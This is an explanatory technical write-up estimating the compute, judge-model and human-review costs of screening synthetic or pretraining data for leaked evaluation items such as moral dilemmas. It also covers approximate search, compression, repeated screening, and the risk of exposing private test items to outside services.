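Screening a set of synthetic dilemmas takes little compute compared with generating it. Screening an entire pretraining corpus with a large embedding model can take tens of thousands of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). No published account gives the compute used to screen for a value evaluation, so the figures below come from code, web text and other data. The difference in data matters less for compute than for accuracy, because compute depends mainly on the amount of text and the number of items.

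### Three separate costs

| Step | Approximate cost | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2*PT* operations | *P* = parameters of the embedding model, *T* = tokens in the corpus |
| Comparing | 2*Nnd* operations | *N* = training chunks, *n* = evaluation items, *d* = numbers in each embedding |
| Judging | *nk*(*t*ᵢₙ*p*ᵢₙ + *t*ₒᵤₜ*p*ₒᵤₜ) | *k* = candidates per item, *t* = tokens per call, *p* = price per token |

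Yang and colleagues give the complexity of an embedding search as O(*MN* + *M* + *N*), where *M* and *N* are the sizes of the training and test sets. The formula covers *MN* comparisons and *M* + *N* embeddings, but not how much computation each one takes. Embedding a 500-token chunk with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 trillion additions and multiplications, while comparing two vectors of 4,096 numbers takes about 8,000. A developer could therefore compare a chunk with roughly a billion evaluation items using the same amount of computation as embedding it.

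The number of judge calls doesn't depend on the size of the corpus as long as *k* is fixed. It grows with the corpus if the screen instead sends every pair above a threshold to the judge. It also grows if the developer splits the corpus into parts and takes *k* candidates from each.

### Embedding the text

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 GB of text with an 8-billion-parameter model in about two days on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. That is 384 GPU-hours, or about 1.5 per gigabyte. The other figures in the table are estimates calculated from this rate. Those in the last column hold only if compute falls in proportion to the size of the embedding model.

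| Text | Size | GPU-hours, 8B model | GPU-hours, 0.6B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 dilemmas of 500 tokens | 0.2 GB | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Olmo 3's post-training data | 4.4 GB | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything the team embedded | 260 GB | 384 | 29 |
| Pretraining corpus 100 times the sample | 26 TB | 38,000 | 2,900 |

The listed dataset sizes don't add up to 260 GB, possibly because the main pretraining mix is listed at 6.0 TB when the "6T" in its name means 6 trillion tokens. At about 4 bytes per token, the mix would be 24 TB and a 1% sample would be 240 GB, which is consistent with the 260 GB figure.

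The rate looks optimistic. At 4 bytes per token, 260 GB is 65 billion tokens, so each GPU would have run at about three quarters of its theoretical peak speed for two days. *It's All Training* (2026), a recipe for training models on fully synthetic data, assumes 20% of peak in its estimates. At 20%, the figures in the table would be nearly four times as high. Olmo 3's post-training data would need only about 25 GPU-hours, but the pretraining corpus would need about 145,000.

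Embedding synthetic data appears to take at most a tenth of the GPU time needed to generate it. *It's All Training* reports 10,804 GPU-hours for generation and 39 for embeddings, though the embeddings may have covered only part of the text. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that NVIDIA used a 31-billion-parameter model to translate English documents into Indian languages, which took 0.335 GPU-hours per million input tokens after optimisation. Embedding a million tokens takes about 0.006 GPU-hours at the rate above, or 0.022 at the more cautious rate. The models differ in size, and the hardware may differ too.

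### When is embedding "prohibitive"?

In their survey of mid-training, Tu and colleagues write that embedding-based methods "incur prohibitive computational costs for large-scale datasets". They give no figures, and whether the cost is prohibitive depends on the budget of whoever is screening the data.

A developer can compare the cost with that of the training run. Training a model with *P*ₘ parameters on *T* tokens takes about 6*P*ₘ*T* operations, and embedding the same tokens with a model of *P*ₑ parameters takes 2*P*ₑ*T*. So embedding adds a fraction

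2*P*ₑ*T* / 6*P*ₘ*T* = *P*ₑ / 3*P*ₘ

to the cost of one pass through the data. The corpus size cancels out. With an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, the fraction is 38% for a 7-billion-parameter language model and 4% for one with 70 billion. With a 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model, it is 3% and 0.3%.

*FLUX* (2026) describes a case that gives the survey's claim some support. Its developers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and used only n-grams to screen about 62 million documents (60 billion tokens), about as much text as Spiesberger and colleagues embedded. Embedding those documents with the same 8-billion-parameter model would have taken 89% as much compute as training the largest FLUX model on them once. A small embedding model would have taken 7%.

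An outside auditor has no training budget to compare the cost of screening with, so only the absolute cost matters. Spiesberger and colleagues, who were outside auditors, write that their budget did not allow them to embed the full pretraining corpus.

The claim therefore holds for corpora of trillions of tokens if the embedding model is large or the budget is small. It is doubtful for mid-training. Dolmino, Olmo 3's mid-training data, has about 100 billion tokens, which would take around 590 GPU-hours, or three days on eight GPUs, and about 12 days at 20% of peak. The claim is wrong for post-training data, where synthetic dilemmas usually go.

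Developers also seem to limit embedding searches to smaller datasets. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of compact models, reports using n-grams on the pretraining corpus but searching the fine-tuning data with embeddings, then having a model judge and afterward people check the matches. The K2 Team checked all its data against 208 benchmarks with n-grams, according to *K2-Horizon*. Embedding the team's 10 trillion synthetic tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 59,000 GPU-hours at the faster rate.

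String-based methods also take energy and time. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) estimates the energy used by two methods of removing duplicates from a corpus of manufacturing texts. MinHash, which estimates how many word sequences two documents share, used 1,108 watt-hours over about 37 hours on eight processor cores. The embedding method used 1,498 watt-hours, nearly all of it during 3.6 hours on one GPU. If the embedding method ran only on the text left after MinHash, the gap would be wider for equal amounts of text.

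### Exact and approximate search

Exact, or brute-force, search compares every training vector with every evaluation item. Faiss, a widely used search tool, does this by handling a large batch of queries as one matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024, *The Faiss library*).

Suppose the 260 GB of text makes 130 million chunks of 500 tokens, and the four benchmarks have about 2,000 items between them. With 4,096 numbers per vector, comparing every chunk with every item takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 11 seconds on one H100 at 20% of peak. Moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, because the vectors fill about 1.1 TB at two bytes per number.

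Approximate indexes avoid most of the comparisons, at the price of sometimes missing a close match. There are two common kinds.

- An inverted-file index groups the training vectors into *K* clusters, each with a central point. A search finds the *P* central points nearest to the evaluation item and looks only inside those clusters.
- A graph index links each vector to its nearest neighbours and to a few distant ones. A search moves from vector to vector along these links, getting closer to the item. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that one setting, the length of the queue of vectors still to explore, trades speed against recall.

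For an inverted-file index with clusters of equal size, Douze and colleagues give the number of comparisons per query as

*K* + *PN*/*K*

which is lowest when *K* = √(*PN*). With a million vectors and 16 clusters searched, the best *K* is 4,000. Each query then needs 4,000 + 4,000 = 8,000 comparisons instead of a million. Real clusters are uneven, and *P* has to rise with *K* to keep the same accuracy, so the actual saving is smaller.

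The loss of recall depends on the settings. In one test with up to a billion image vectors, Douze and colleagues set *P* so that the search found the true nearest neighbour for 90% of queries. If a screen would otherwise catch 72% of leaks and the index made it miss 10% of those, recall would fall to about 65%. Most of the additional misses would probably be scenario-level reuse. A light rewording is likely to be in the same cluster as the evaluation item, while the museum guard's story could easily be in a cluster that the search skips.

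Douze and colleagues also drew their queries and stored vectors from the same distribution. Dilemmas written by people and a corpus written by a model may match less closely, so recall could be lower than in a published benchmark. A developer can check by running an exact search for a few dozen items and counting how many of the same neighbours the index returns.

For most screens, though, an approximate index isn't worth building. In the same test, the best number of clusters was about 15 to 20 times √*N*, which is at least 170,000 for 130 million vectors. Assigning every vector to a cluster by exact comparison would take about 85 times as many comparisons as checking every vector against 2,000 evaluation items. Faster assignment methods exist, but an index mainly saves work when a very large number of queries follow.

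#### Compressed vectors

Compression is more useful because storage is the bigger problem. Product quantization cuts each vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the closest entry in a short list of typical pieces. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes using it to index chunks of web text for retrieval. The 130 million vectors would take 8.3 GB instead of 1.1 TB at 64 bytes per vector, one of the sizes Douze and colleagues tested on text embeddings.

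Compression slightly changes every similarity, so a threshold chosen on the original vectors may no longer give the same recall. The usual remedy is to use the compressed vectors only to pick a generous shortlist, perhaps 1,000 chunks per item, then recalculate those similarities from the full vectors. This still misses any leak that the compressed search leaves off the shortlist.

### Paying the judge

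Judging 100 candidates from each of the five Olmo 3 datasets for each of the 468 CodeForces problems takes 468 × 100 × 5 = 234,000 calls. The costs in the table use assumed prices, because providers often change theirs. The small model costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and the large model costs $5 and $25. A CodeForces call has 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and a dilemma call has 1,500 and 500.

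| Calls | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 234,000 CodeForces pairs | $940 | $8,200 |
| The same, with 8,192 output tokens each | $6,000 | $50,000 |
| 50,000 pairs of dilemmas | $110 | $1,000 |

The second row uses the output limit that Spiesberger and colleagues set for their judge. The length of the judge's reasoning greatly affects the cost, because output tokens cost five or six times as much as input tokens here.

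NVIDIA kept the judge's output short by asking for one sentence of reasoning and a few labels. Its pipeline also cut each text to 8,000 characters, keeping the beginning and end, which could remove a dilemma from the middle of a long conversation. The benchmarks contain about 30,000 questions. If the limit of 24 candidates per question applied once to the whole dataset, the pipeline would make at most 720,000 calls to the judge, which would cost about $18,000 at the assumed large-model price.

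Human review may cost more than running the judge model. If the judge flags 3% of the 50,000 pairs of dilemmas and a reviewer spends one minute on each flagged pair, the review takes 25 hours.

### Cheaper screens and what they miss

**A smaller embedding model reduces computation.** NVIDIA used one with 0.6 billion parameters, which needs about a thirteenth as much as an 8-billion-parameter model. At a threshold of 0.85, which flagged no distractors, embedding similarity alone found 61.2% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions. The pipeline found translations almost entirely through the judge. NVIDIA did not test a larger embedding model, so the loss from using a small one is unknown. The loss seems most likely to matter for scenario-level reuse, where similarity is already weak.

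A developer can safely remove exact duplicates before embedding, because one embedding can represent all the copies. Using n-grams to choose which texts to embed is riskier because it would exclude most rewordings. For a value evaluation, a developer could use a small classifier to skip code and mathematics. This could save most of the compute on a mixed corpus, but it would miss a dilemma in an unexpected place, such as a short story requested during a programming session.

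**A stricter filter before the judge.** *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* acknowledges that a leak below the pipeline's limits for both embedding similarity and n-gram overlap never reaches the judge, so it stays in the data. The museum guard's story could well be such a leak.

**A developer could replace the judge with a fine-tuned classifier.** Spiesberger and colleagues trained two, which missed 11% and 16% of the duplicates their judge had found. A model that uses 3 billion parameters per token, like their classifier for MBPP, could read 50,000 pairs of dilemmas in under an hour on one H100. But having the large model label 13,000 pairs of dilemmas for training, about as many as each of those classifiers used, would cost about $260, a quarter of the price of judging all 50,000. The saving is therefore modest unless the developer screens repeatedly.

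Searching summaries of the conflict, which may be the most promising way to detect scenario-level reuse, adds to the cost because a language model has to read every training example. For 100,000 dilemmas, with 700 tokens of input and 60 of output each, the small model would cost about $53. For a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, the input alone would cost $3 million, which is prohibitive.

### Screening new data every round

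A developer may generate new data many times, for example after each round of training. Keeping the old embeddings avoids most of the repeated work.

| What has changed | What to redo |
|---|---|
| New training data | Embed the new data, compare it with every item and judge the new candidates |
| New or edited evaluation items | Embed those items, compare them with all stored vectors and judge their candidates |
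| The judge's prompt | Judge the stored pairs again |
| The embedding model, chunk length or removal of templates | Embed everything again and recalibrate the threshold |

Suppose each of ten rounds adds 4.4 GB of text. Re-embedding all the accumulated text every round takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times as long as embedding one round's text, or about 360 GPU-hours at the faster rate. Embedding only the new text each round takes about 65 GPU-hours in total.

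Researchers in other fields already compute embeddings once and reuse them. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) describes selecting medical scans and reports by their embeddings. Once the embeddings had been computed, each new selection took less than an hour on a single processor. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports that computing embeddings took 1,650 GPU-hours and that all its experiments reused them.

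The stored vectors take up more space than the text. A 500-token chunk is about 2 KB, while its embedding of 4,096 numbers is 8 KB at two bytes per number. A developer who can't store all the vectors can compare each batch of them with the evaluation items and then delete it, but will have to embed the whole corpus again to check any new evaluation item.

Repeated judging is more of a problem than repeated embedding. With 500 items and 100 candidates per item from every round, ten rounds take 500,000 judge calls. A developer could instead keep, for each item, one list of the 100 nearest examples from all rounds and judge only the new entries. If every round's data is equally similar to the evaluation, new examples make up half of each list after the second round, a third after the third, and so on. The total is then 50,000 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 146,000 calls.

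The shared list is riskier, however, because harmless neighbours from earlier rounds can fill it and leave no room for a new leak. Separate lists for each round avoid this, and even 500,000 calls to the small model would cost only about $1,100.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a deduplication pipeline that accepts some false positives so that the team can run it regularly as new data arrives. To remove evaluation items, the team drops any document that contains at least 30% of an item's distinct 13-grams. Like other string matching, this would miss most reworded dilemmas.

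### Exposing the evaluation to an outside service

Each call to a model judge includes an evaluation item. If the judge runs on another company's servers, a screen with 100 candidates per item sends that company each held-out dilemma 100 times, and does so again in every later round. An outside embedding service also receives each item, but only once.

NVIDIA ran both its embedding model and its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, through remote endpoints. This exposed little, because most of its 30 benchmarks are public. Sending out a private set of moral dilemmas is riskier, because the set loses its value if any developer trains on it. The service's terms may rule out training on customers' inputs, but the developer running the screen still has to rely on those terms and on how the company handles its logs. The risk is greatest when the judge and the generator come from the same company. If the items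 entered that company's training data, its next model could reproduce them in the synthetic data that the screen is meant to keep clean.

Running everything locally avoids this. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded their data with a publicly downloadable model, and both of their classifiers started from open models. The computation is affordable, but a local judge may be less accurate than the best commercial model, and nobody has compared the two on dilemmas.

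As a compromise, the developer could have a strong outside judge label pairs built from public dilemmas, fine-tune a local classifier on those labels, and use only the classifier on the held-out dilemmas, so that they never leave the developer's machines. The developer would then need to check that the classifier works on items it hasn't seen, using a few hundred hand-labelled pairs.

The screen's output also needs protection, because a file of flagged pairs contains the evaluation items next to their closest rewordings, often with an explanation of why they match. Spiesberger and colleagues published their hand-labelled pairs, which is helpful for public benchmarks. If the evaluation is private, publishing such a file, or leaving it in a folder that someone later collects for training, would leak the items more thoroughly than most of the examples the screen removed.
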